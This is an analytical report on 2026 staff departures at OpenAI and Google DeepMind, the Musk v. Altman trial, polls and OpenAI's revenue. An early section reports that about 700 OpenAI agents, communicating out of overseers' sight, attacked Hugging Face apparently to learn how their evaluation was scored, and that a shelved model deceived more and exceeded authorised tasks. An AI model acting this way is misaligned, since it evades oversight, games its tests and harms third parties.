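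The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but the work continued. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access to the company. This keeps formal outside scrutiny in place, though METR will learn less if the staff it interviews are afraid to talk.

### Did the departures harm safety or reveal a problem?

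The Hugging Face attack is the obvious candidate for harm resulting from the departures. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another when OpenAI believed it had isolated them, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring their evaluation. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

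Most of the 2026 departures came too late to have caused it, because staff at OpenAI first noticed the agents' messages in May. Heidecke's exit became public in July, the reported break-up of Preparedness came at the end of that month, and the dismissals and Robinson's resignation came later. Only the changes of 2024 and the end of Mission Alignment in February 2026 came early enough.

Of those, the loss of Superalignment is the most plausible cause, because the team studied how people can control highly capable AI. If it had kept its leaders and received the computing power it was promised, it might have developed better ways to monitor agents. But OpenAI had two years to rebuild, and it hired specialists such as Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Counting only departures therefore overstates how much knowledge the company had lost.

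Lack of knowledge also doesn't explain the incident very well, because staff noticed several warning signs before the attack and still let the evaluations continue. The loss of a respected colleague who would have objected is a more plausible explanation, because such a person could have made a difference. But nobody has identified a person whose absence changed what OpenAI did.

The claim that the departures revealed an existing problem is easier to support. In 2024, Leike had complained about OpenAI's safety processes as well as its research priorities, and the events of June and July 2026 exposed weak processes. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was getting close to AGI without being ready to handle it. Both had worked close to the problem, and Kokotajlo expected to lose a lot by speaking out.

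These warnings came two years before the attack and were too general to predict it. Almost any serious accident at OpenAI would have seemed to confirm them. Brundage's warning applied to every frontier lab, so it gave customers no reason to prefer a competitor. After the attack, House Democrats wrote to both Anthropic and OpenAI about rogue agents, which suggests that at least part of the problem was common to the industry. In 2024, a partner could reasonably have taken the resignations as a reason to ask OpenAI how it responded to safety warnings.

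OpenAI's decisions after the attack are evidence on the other side. In early August it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what it called a critical threshold. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

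Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, especially for a company preparing to list its shares. OpenAI's decision to do so shows that, after most of the departures, it still had people who could find a serious problem and persuade its leaders to act. If the departures had left nobody able to object, OpenAI would probably have released the model.

The decision is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do without outside pressure. It came two months after a public disaster, while politicians and regulators were watching. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back a model that exceeded its instructions, since business customers don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorised. It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A better test of OpenAI's safety culture would be whether it delays a model over a danger that customers can't see and competitors are ignoring.

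The shelving also came only days before news of the dismissals, but a partner can infer little about one from the other. OpenAI may have taken a test result seriously that autumn while mistreating people who raised concerns. The reverse is also possible, if the three did mishandle information.

### Whether safety staff have more influence inside research

OpenAI defended the July reorganisation mainly by arguing that safety staff would gain influence by joining the research division. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that Chen told staff safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A safety team that joins a project at the start can change the training itself, while one that sees the model only shortly before launch can recommend a delay, but by then the company has paid for the training and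 promised customers a date.

Moving risk experts closer to engineers may also mean that someone acts on their warnings. A central team can end up filing reports that the people building the model never use. OpenAI still had a central Preparedness team during the months when its agents were misbehaving, so having one was not enough to prevent the attack.

The main objection is that safety staff lose independence when they report to the person responsible for producing the next model. Glaese, who now runs both research and safety, has to weigh a delay against the research division's goals. Under the old structure, a conflict between research and safety was more likely to reach someone above both. Splitting the work by type of risk also creates a problem, because the cyber and biology specialists could each find a model acceptable even though its combined abilities were dangerous. Jain, to whom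 all the specialists report, would have to notice the combined risk.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under the new structure, and Jain publicly gave alignment as the reason, which is early support for Chen's argument. But this is only one case, and a separate safety team might have stopped the same model. OpenAI had also delayed a model before the merger, at the request of Kolter's board committee, which sits outside the research division.

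To judge whether the merger has weakened safety, a partner needs to know who can stop a launch that Glaese or Chen wants to go ahead with. When The Next Web reported on the August slowdown, OpenAI had not said who decided on it. Reporting to a research executive matters much less if Jain can take a disagreement directly to Kolter's committee. The committee may never hear the most important objections if every one has to pass through Glaese first.

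## Musk v. Altman, 2026: a chief executive's honesty argued in court

Kolter's committee can stop a dangerous launch only if OpenAI's executives tell it the truth about the model. In April and May 2026, former directors and executives testified in a federal court in Oakland, California, that Sam Altman had not always told them the truth. Partners rarely get evidence like this about a supplier's leader, because former colleagues seldom have to answer hostile questions under oath. The trial offers an unusually good chance to see how much a partner can learn from a chief executive's reputation.

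### A verdict about timing

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed the charity's purpose and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. Musk demanded up to $134 billion and the removal of both men, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He also wanted the court to undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

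On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was not bound by the finding, but she accepted it and dismissed the claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Jurors answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form (MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court*, 2026). They did not reach the alleged betrayal or, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted, OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff.

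Altman's honesty dominated the trial. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors that OpenAI's side could not win if they didn't believe Altman. OpenAI's side won because Musk had sued too late, a question that depended on what he had known and when. The verdict is therefore not evidence either way about Altman's honesty.

The outcome did remove a more concrete danger for OpenAI's partners, since the company could have lost its two top executives at once if Musk had won. Musk said he would appeal, but Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought findings of this kind could very rarely be appealed.

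### What the witnesses knew at first hand

In cross-examination, Molo cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to others, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. The eight accounts were not all independent, because some of the accusers were repeating what they had heard from another, Mira Murati.

On the first page of his 52-page memo to the independent directors, Ilya Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." In his October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He said he had not asked several of the people named in the memo whether her stories were true because "it didn't occur to me." He had since concluded that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation."

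Sutskever did describe one episode from direct experience, in which Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. That is a legitimate complaint, though a manager may do the same thing to avoid an argument, without having planned to deceive anyone.

Murati made the most specific allegation. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026), she said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviews models. She checked with Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. Sutskever's memo appears to contain the same story, about GPT-4 Turbo, but he heard it from Murati and did not know whether the model had gone through the board. A partner therefore has reason to treat the two accounts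 as one allegation from one witness.

That allegation can at least be checked against Kwon's recollection and the legal department's messages, which should show what advice the department gave. Murati knew firsthand that two colleagues had given her different accounts, but she didn't know why. Altman may have lied or misunderstood the lawyers.

When asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, Murati paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." A private memo she had written to Altman in September 2022 also came out at trial. In it she complained of "constant panic" and of trying to do everything at once. She wrote it long before she ran a competing lab, so rivalry can't explain it, but it is about poor management rather than dishonesty.

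Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley knew firsthand what Altman told the board. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty (Piedmont Exedra). But directors depended largely on executives for information about life inside the company.

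| Witness | Knew directly | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Altman's conflicting statements to him and Pachocki | Holds an OpenAI stake; thinks OpenAI probably pays his legal fees; started a rival lab |
| Murati | The conflicting accounts of the safety review | Runs a rival lab that lost three senior people to OpenAI |
| Toner | What Altman told the board | Left the board when Altman returned; Altman and Sutskever had earlier discussed asking her to leave |
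| McCauley | What Altman told the board | Left the board when Altman returned |
| Joshua Achiam | His own dealings with Altman | OpenAI employee at the time, with a stake worth over $50 million |
| Bret Taylor | Altman's disclosures to the board since late 2023 | Chairs OpenAI's board |
| Musk | The early negotiations over OpenAI's structure | Owns a competitor; wanted Altman removed |

Sutskever's interests conflict. His new company might gain if customers and researchers lost faith in OpenAI, but his stake in OpenAI would lose value. Achiam and Taylor had much simpler reasons to defend Altman. These interests don't make any witness wrong, and few people without an interest in OpenAI would have been close enough to know anything useful.

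### Altman's defence and Musk's own record

Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He said he had not tried to deceive the board and regretted "misunderstandings" with it. He also said he did not think he had misled people he did business with. When Molo asked whether those people would agree, Altman said he could not answer for them.

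Achiam testified that Altman had been honest in "all of my direct experiences with him." This firsthand testimony doesn't contradict the accusers' complaint that Altman told different people different things, because someone who was always told the truth would have had no reason to notice if others were told something else.

Taylor's testimony concerned conflicts of interest, which may matter more to suppliers. Altman held stakes in companies that dealt with OpenAI, including the payments company Stripe, the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Taylor said Altman had been forthright about these conflicts and sent a note detailing them before the board updated its policy. Altman said he generally stayed out of decisions where he might have a conflict. A chip maker competing with Cerebras would still want to know who made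 each purchasing decision.

OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that the vast majority of staff had signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return. But two signatories gave reasons other than confidence in his character. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on AI safety, told the court she signed because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a Business Insider article reposted by SarkariForms. Sutskever said he had signed to save the company.

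The defence also attacked Musk's credibility. He conceded that he had been mistaken when he claimed in 2023 to have donated $100 million to OpenAI. The true figure was about $38 million. Emails showed that in 2017 he had discussed giving OpenAI a for-profit arm, and Altman testified that Musk at first suggested taking 90% of the shares. KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom recorded Musk agreeing that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and that xAI has the same problem.

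Musk's errors do not weaken Murati's account, because she did not rely on him for it. But they matter to a customer thinking of leaving OpenAI for xAI over concerns about honesty. Campbell was critical of OpenAI but thought xAI's approach to safety was probably worse.

A partner will find it harder to compare Altman with the leaders of Anthropic or Google DeepMind, because no court has spent three weeks hearing their former colleagues and reading their private messages. Altman's record may look worse partly because lawyers with subpoenas searched for the most damaging evidence.

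### What a partner can infer

If Altman did mislead his directors, a partner would have most reason to doubt what OpenAI tells it about incidents and any promise that is not in a contract. In both cases the partner depends on executives, as the board did, for information it can't easily check. An executive who wrongly says that lawyers have waived a safety review could also wrongly assure a customer that a review took place.

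The same evidence has little bearing on whether the service runs. The service apparently kept working during the 2023 crisis, after trust between Altman and the directors had collapsed.

One objection is that a chief executive might mislead directors who could obstruct him but still be careful with a customer who could sue. WilmerHale's finding that statements to customers and investors did not cause the 2023 dismissal weakly supports this objection.

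The testimony about Altman's honesty also mostly concerned events in or before 2023, under a different board. Zico Kolter testified about the later period, saying that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people worked on safety there. The Hugging Face attack came two months after his testimony, and OpenAI was slow to trace it to its own models, a delay nobody could have predicted from an assessment of Altman's honesty.

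A partner can learn from the trial without deciding whether Altman is a liar. Murati checked the claim about the legal department by asking the lawyer concerned. A hospital that hears from an OpenAI executive that a model has passed a safety review can likewise ask the people who ran the review for the result. When OpenAI forecasts that it will need more capacity, a data centre owner can insist on a minimum payment in the contract. These precautions could prevent a large loss if the accusations are accurate, and they have little downside even if the accusations are unfair.

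### Fame, liking and trust in the polls

Most people form their opinions of AI executives knowing far less than the witnesses did. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) and *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) come from the same survey, completed just before the trial. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, published two other polls, *TOP National CEO Poll June 2025* (2025) and *TOP MC Trump Relationship to Big Tech topline* (2026). Lahiri's *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) and TechSpot reported on an August 2026 poll about trust by CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab.

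| Poll | Sample | Question | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight Project, June 2025 | National sample | Very favorable to very unfavorable opinion of "OpenAI CEO Sam Altman" | 14% favourable, 50% unfavourable, 36% not sure | – |
| Tech Oversight Project, January 2026 | About 1,800 people | "What is your overall opinion of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman?" | 26% favourable, 30% unfavourable, 44% no opinion | – |
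| Verasight, April 2026 | 2,000 US adults | "How favorable or unfavorable is your opinion" of each executive | 18% favourable, 28% unfavourable, 31% unfamiliar | 12% favourable, 13% unfavourable, 50% unfamiliar |
| CNBC and Generation Lab, August 2026 | 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 | Whether they trust each leader to act responsibly | 31% trust | 24% trust |

Altman was better known than Amodei in April but less liked. Among people with a favourable or unfavourable view of each man, about 39% viewed Altman favourably, compared with 48% for Amodei. But more people trusted Altman than Amodei in the August poll, three months after Altman's former colleagues had accused him of lying. Altman ranked second of the nine leaders listed, behind Satya Nadella.

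These results do not establish that Altman is more honest than Amodei. Almost every respondent gave an opinion of Amodei, with about 75% distrusting him and 24% trusting him, yet half of US adults had not known who he was in April. He may have become better known by August, and younger people may follow AI more closely, but many respondents probably knew little about him. A majority distrusted every leader on the list, so some answers may have reflected dislike of the whole industry.

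Opinions of a company can also differ from opinions of its leader. Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th in a survey of the reputations of America's 100 most visible brands, according to The Washington Times (2026). Politics influences these scores too. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Altman's honesty is unlikely to explain that gap, since members of both parties were rating a company with the same chief executive.

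The polls don't measure the trial's effect on Altman's reputation either. Both Tech Oversight Project polls predate the trial, and they differ by 20 points on his unfavourable rating. Opinion may have shifted in the seven months between them, but differences in sampling could also produce a gap that large. Verasight's April survey would be a useful baseline if the company asked the same question again.

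### Investors and the postponed share sale

Investors have more reason than the public to study the testimony, because their OpenAI shares could lose value if the chief executive misled them. The company was valued at $852 billion during the trial. The trial lawyer James Rubinowitz told Reuters that the verdict had removed the largest legal threat to a stock market listing, but that institutional investors would be doing "their own credibility analysis on Altman." Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, called the result a "huge win" despite "scrapes and bruises" to Altman's persona. Both men were giving opinions, and neither measured a change in what investors would pay.

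In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing AI safety and alignment (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). He told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). His explanation is plausible, since the Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier and OpenAI had slowed work on its next model in August. Unstated doubts about Altman could also have contributed. When OpenAI does sell shares, the price and investors' questions about its governance will be better evidence of such doubts than the delay is.

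There is even less evidence about customers. No one has published a count of how many left or stayed because of the testimony, and the attack on Hugging Face came so soon afterwards that its effect would now be hard to separate from that of the testimony.

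## OpenAI, 2026: commercial and operating executives leave

The attack on Hugging Face and a series of executive departures both make it hard to isolate the trial's effect on customers. Between April and August 2026, OpenAI lost its second-in-command, its chief revenue officer, the head of its data centres and the executive who had built much of its business side. These departures are the closest thing to a test, at any large lab, of whether partners suffer when the people they deal with leave.

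### Who left, and why

| When | Who | Time at OpenAI | Stated reason | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kevin Weil, head of OpenAI for Science | Nearly two years | OpenAI was absorbing the group | Research, product and infrastructure teams |
| April | Bill Peebles, head of the video tool Sora | – | Defended exploratory research in a farewell note | OpenAI closed Sora |
| April | Srinivas Narayanan, technology chief for business applications | Over three years | Linked the timing to product releases | Thibault Sottiaux ran the developer service by August |
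| April | Three leaders of Stargate, the data centre programme | – | Joined Meta | Unclear |
| June | Barret Zoph, head of enterprise sales | Five months, in a second spell | Unclear | Unclear |
| July | Fidji Simo, second-in-command | Under a year | Chronic illness | Mostly Greg Brockman |
| August | Brad Lightcap, former chief operating officer | Eight years | To "start something new" | Had given up the operating job in April |
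| August | Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | Eight or nine months | "Other opportunities" | Dali Rajic, from the security company Wiz |
| August | Kaylin Voss, head of sales in the Americas | Five months | Returned to Salesforce | Unclear |
| August | Chris Malone, head of data centres | 17 months | None | Three managers under Sachin Katti |

Published totals vary with the seniority of the people counted. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* cites a Business Insider tally in which Malone is the fourteenth senior departure of the year, and another count of seven departures or replacements since April. Which jobs were affected matters more to a partner than the total. In May, a large American customer with a problem could have raised it with Voss, Zoph, Dresser or Lightcap. By the end of August, all four had left or announced that they were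 leaving.

Lightcap's exit ended longer-standing relationships. Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, called it the most significant of the year because Lightcap had set up the company's first finance, legal, sales and partnership teams. During the November 2023 crisis, he contacted more than 40 major customers within 48 hours, according to Phoenix News' *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). Contracts don't record that kind of relationship, so Rajic, who started in late August, would have to build it afresh.

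Simo's reason is the easiest to accept. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that she moved to a part-time advisory role after her illness worsened during medical leave. An illness, like the sudden deaths that researchers study, is little evidence of what an executive privately thought of the company. But it can lead to other exits. Simo had recruited Dresser, who left a month after her, and Voss resigned a week after Dresser.

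Dresser wrote on LinkedIn that leaving was her own "difficult decision". Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s new revenue chief has a simple mission*, cited sources who suggested that OpenAI had decided to let her go. Malone seems to have left because of a reorganisation. OpenAI moved him from reporting to Brockman to reporting to Katti, a vice president, and divided his responsibilities among others. A TechCrunch analysis, carried in translation by the Ukrainian site Internetua (2026), described an executive's departure after such a demotion as unsurprising.

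The three Stargate leaders probably left for a better offer, since all of them went to Meta. They may also have had less to build at OpenAI. Phoenix News reports that OpenAI had shelved an extension of its Texas campus and a site in Britain because money was hard to raise, and suggests that Meta might take over the Texas extension. If it does, a contractor there could end up working for the same people at Meta.

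The disagreement most relevant to partners was over whether OpenAI could afford its commitments, and it did not lead to a departure. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told colleagues that OpenAI was not ready to list its shares in 2026 and worried about Altman's plan to spend $600 billion over five years. Phoenix News, citing The Information, reports that Altman began leaving her out of some financial discussions. Friar stayed, so a data centre owner who watched only for resignations would have missed the dispute. The listing slipped to 2027, though Altman gave safety as the reason.

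### Authority gathers under Greg Brockman

Brockman gained responsibilities as other executives left. He took over products when Simo went on leave, and a reorganisation then gave him almost the whole commercial operation, according to Parekh. The infrastructure teams report to him too. Brockman decided to hire Rajic, a source told Forlini for *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?* (2026).

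One person can now settle disputes over computing capacity, which often involve sales, product and infrastructure at once. This could help a large customer. Brockman also told CNBC that he and Altman were both "a constant" at the company.

However, the arrangement adds to key-person risk. If Brockman left, OpenAI would lose the head of its products, sales and data centres. Altman's departure could also lead to Brockman's, since Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023. Brockman's record as a manager is mixed. Internetua notes that he gave up most management duties in 2019, and that Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* describes him as a disruptive influence who encouraged internal rivalry.

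### What happened to Sora and the science group

Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported Peebles's resignation on 17 April, weeks after OpenAI announced that it would end support for Sora. His exit therefore gave customers no advance warning of the closure.

Sora users had little time to adjust. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reported that Sora would end on 26 April. *Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles exit OpenAI*, a reposted TechCrunch article, dated the shutdown decision to March, which implies between four and eight weeks' notice. That is enough time to download some videos, but not much for an advertising agency to replace a tool it has built its production around.

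Sora's cost was a better warning. The same TechCrunch article put its computing losses at about $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, when OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $25 billion. Sora also had little to do with the business customers OpenAI had chosen to focus on. Anyone deciding whether to build on a lab's secondary product could have asked what it cost to run and whether it served the lab's main customers.

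OpenAI for Science ended with less disruption. It had about ten people, and its main product, a research tool called Prism, moved to the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the company was folding the group's work into its model, product and infrastructure teams. Prism's users kept the tool but lost its dedicated team, so they had some reason to expect slower improvements.

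A more serious threat to a business customer had no obvious connection with staff departures. According to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, OpenAI decided to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, then reversed the decision on 2 December. Cursor now belongs to Elon Musk's group and is called Grok Build. OpenAI most likely decided to cut it off because a rival had bought it. Huxiu suggests that OpenAI changed its mind because it needed the revenue.

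### Did customers spend less?

OpenAI grew fastest while most of the commercial executives were leaving, and stopped growing after they had gone.

| Date in 2026 | Annualized revenue | Departures since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | About $25 billion | – |
| End of June | About $28 billion | Weil, Peebles, Narayanan, Stargate leaders, Zoph |
| Mid-August | Over $40 billion | Simo, Lightcap, Dresser |
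| End of September | Almost $50 billion | Voss, Malone |
| End of November | About $50 billion | None of those above |

The June figure is calculated from the 77% growth that OpenAI reported for the third quarter. The equivalent figure for business customers grew by 107%, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. Brockman said that total annualized revenue rose by more than 20% in July, the month Simo left (Benzinga, *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*).

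These figures rule out an immediate loss of customers, but not later harm. Large companies take months to agree a contract, so the summer's sales may reflect work that Dresser's team had done in the spring. Any damage from losing that team would show in the autumn, when growth stopped. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that November's figure was about 20% below the company's target.

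The Journal's sources put much of the blame on GPT-6.2. Some early testers disliked it, and one recommended a competitor's model for coding. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so it cannot be the reason revenue was flat in October.

Competition fits the timing better. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 19 days after OpenAI's popular GPT-6 Astra, and Google followed on 13 October with a Gemini model at a fifth of Astra's price. Huxiu cites shares of estimated spending on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many labs' models. Opus 5.5 took 33.4% in its fourth week, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra in its own fourth week. GPT-6.2 Astra had 5.9% in early December.

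Developers who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably react faster than a bank with an annual contract. Data from Ramp, which handles corporate spending, cover more typical businesses. Parekh, summarising a Financial Times report on 70,000 companies, describes customers moving to cheaper models in August, when OpenAI's low prices were winning it business. Customers who chose OpenAI for its prices would probably leave if a competitor became cheaper, regardless of who ran the sales team.

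According to the Journal's report, insiders attributed the plateau to customers not increasing their spending (cited in Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). That suggests existing customers stayed but did not expand their accounts. The departures may have contributed, since an attentive sales executive can persuade a customer to spend more, but on this evidence competitors' models and prices are more likely to be the main cause.

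### The missing $20 billion

In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later the figure was $50 billion because of a difference in accounting, not a drop in sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that the higher figure came from an attempt to match Anthropic's method. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and records the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales.

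If OpenAI calculated the September and November figures the same way, the change of method does not explain the plateau. A shift in sales towards cloud partners could explain a little of it, because OpenAI would then record less revenue for the same use. OpenAI put ChatGPT Enterprise on Amazon's marketplace on 9 November, but that was too late to have had much effect.

Shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell after both reports. Oracle, which has a contract worth about $300 billion to provide computing for OpenAI, fell 5.5% on the day in October when the lower figure was reported. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell 8% that day and 12% after the December news of the plateau. Some of the October fall was a response to the gap between two figures that were never comparable. A partner that uses annualized revenue to judge whether a lab can pay its bills should at least ask what the figure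 includes. Forlini reports that OpenAI declined to comment on how it calculates its own.

Meanwhile, large partners did more business with OpenAI. On 1 December Amazon's cloud division agreed to send engineers alongside OpenAI's to help companies install AI systems. The next day Salesforce expanded its agreement and said it would give ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex to all its developers and office staff. Dresser and Voss had both come from Salesforce, and Voss returned there. Their exits evidently did not end that relationship, and Voss's return may have helped it. But the companies making these announcements had something to sell, and a customer that reduced its spending would have had no reason to announce it.

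### Preparing for a share sale, or a warning

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and now plans to sell shares in 2027. Parekh sees the departures as a deliberate reorganization before that sale, turning a research lab with famous executives into a company under one operator. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also attributes the departures more to strategy than to the usual movement of AI talent, and quotes a source who called them an overdue removal of "underperforming leadership".

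That account fits the April departures, since OpenAI had decided to stop spending on side projects and the people who ran them left. It doesn't fit the summer departures well, because OpenAI had hired Dresser, Zoph and Voss within the previous year to sell to businesses, which was the work it wanted to concentrate on. Sales to businesses also doubled in the quarter Dresser left, which is hard to reconcile with "underperforming". Either OpenAI hired the wrong people and quickly corrected the mistake, or it had trouble keeping the right ones. Sales staff told Forlini that years of constant change had exhausted them. OpenAI acknowledged the turnover but said it was similar to that at other fast-growing companies.

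The August exits were a late warning of financial trouble. Semafor's *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (2026) had relayed a report on 28 April that the company was missing its revenue and adoption targets. But annualized revenue then grew by 77% in the third quarter, when Simo, Lightcap and Dresser left. A partner that took their exits as a sign of collapse would have been wrong in September, and might have felt vindicated in December, though probably for the wrong reason.

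Investors are hesitating. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. By 6 November it had raised about $11 billion, Huxiu reports. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, but a source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. Customers renewing for a year therefore have little reason to fear for the service. The worry is greater for Oracle's lenders, who depend on payments over a much longer period, and the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record on 4 December.

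OpenAI's prospectus for its share sale could show whether losing the sales leaders hurt the company. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that more than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the year to September, including about 250 that had each brought in over $10 million. If OpenAI published the same counts for the months before and after August, partners could see whether its largest accounts had left, which total annualized revenue cannot show.

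## Google DeepMind, 2026: counting who leaves and who arrives

Google DeepMind lost some of the researchers who built its models in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI mostly lost commercial executives. On 18 June Noam Shazeer, who co-led the development of Gemini, announced that he was joining OpenAI. That weekend John Jumper announced a move to Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. On 5 August Jeff Dean left to start a company, and Demis Hassabis handed daily control of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Two firms have published turnover figures that include DeepMind, but a partner could easily misread them.

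### Who left and who took over

Shazeer had left Google before, frustrated by how slowly it turned chatbot research into products. Google got him back in 2024 by licensing technology from his start-up, Character.ai, for a reported $2.7 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*. The fee was about four times what Microsoft paid Inflection the same year. Shazeer stayed for roughly two years after his return.

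Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Three other senior Google researchers went with him. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* noted that one of them, Oriol Vinyals, had led Gemini alongside Shazeer. Gemini therefore lost two of its leaders in seven weeks. Pichai wrote in his joint announcement with Hassabis that Google would invest in the company, provide it with cloud computing and work with it on machine learning systems. Google may therefore keep some access to what Dean's group knows.

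Kavukcuoglu, who has worked at DeepMind for 13 years, now oversees Gemini, the lab's frontier research and the teams behind the Gemini app. A source told Axios (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026) that he had already been more formally involved in recent model releases than Hassabis, so the handover was more gradual than the change in titles suggests. If Impink and colleagues' findings apply here, his internal promotion should speed the lab's recovery, but the other senior departures should slow it.

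### Why people left

Neither Shazeer nor Jumper gave a public reason. Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times, doubted that money was the main motive and suspected that Anthropic had offered him a better scientific opportunity, in which case a pay rise would not have kept him. Dean told The New York Times that an independent company could make decisions not purely in its financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

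For *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) interviewed three current employees and one former employee. They described generous offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind, and a rush to join OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Google had given some staff large retention bonuses, but employees said these did not make up for the exhaustion.

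Some researchers also felt that DeepMind had become a different kind of employer. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab and were "suddenly" asked to build products for Google (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). DeepMind had also made publishing harder. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers.

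The order of events suggests that Google's trouble with its models came before the departures. One engineer told Nolan that the mistakes began in the summer of 2025, when Google focused on chat and protecting its search business and neglected coding. Shazeer left about a year later. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, but missed that date and another in mid-July. Company sources told Axios that low morale was partly to blame for the delays, so the delays and departures may have made each other worse. But a customer comparing models in spring 2026 could have seen Google falling behind before Shazeer or Jumper left.

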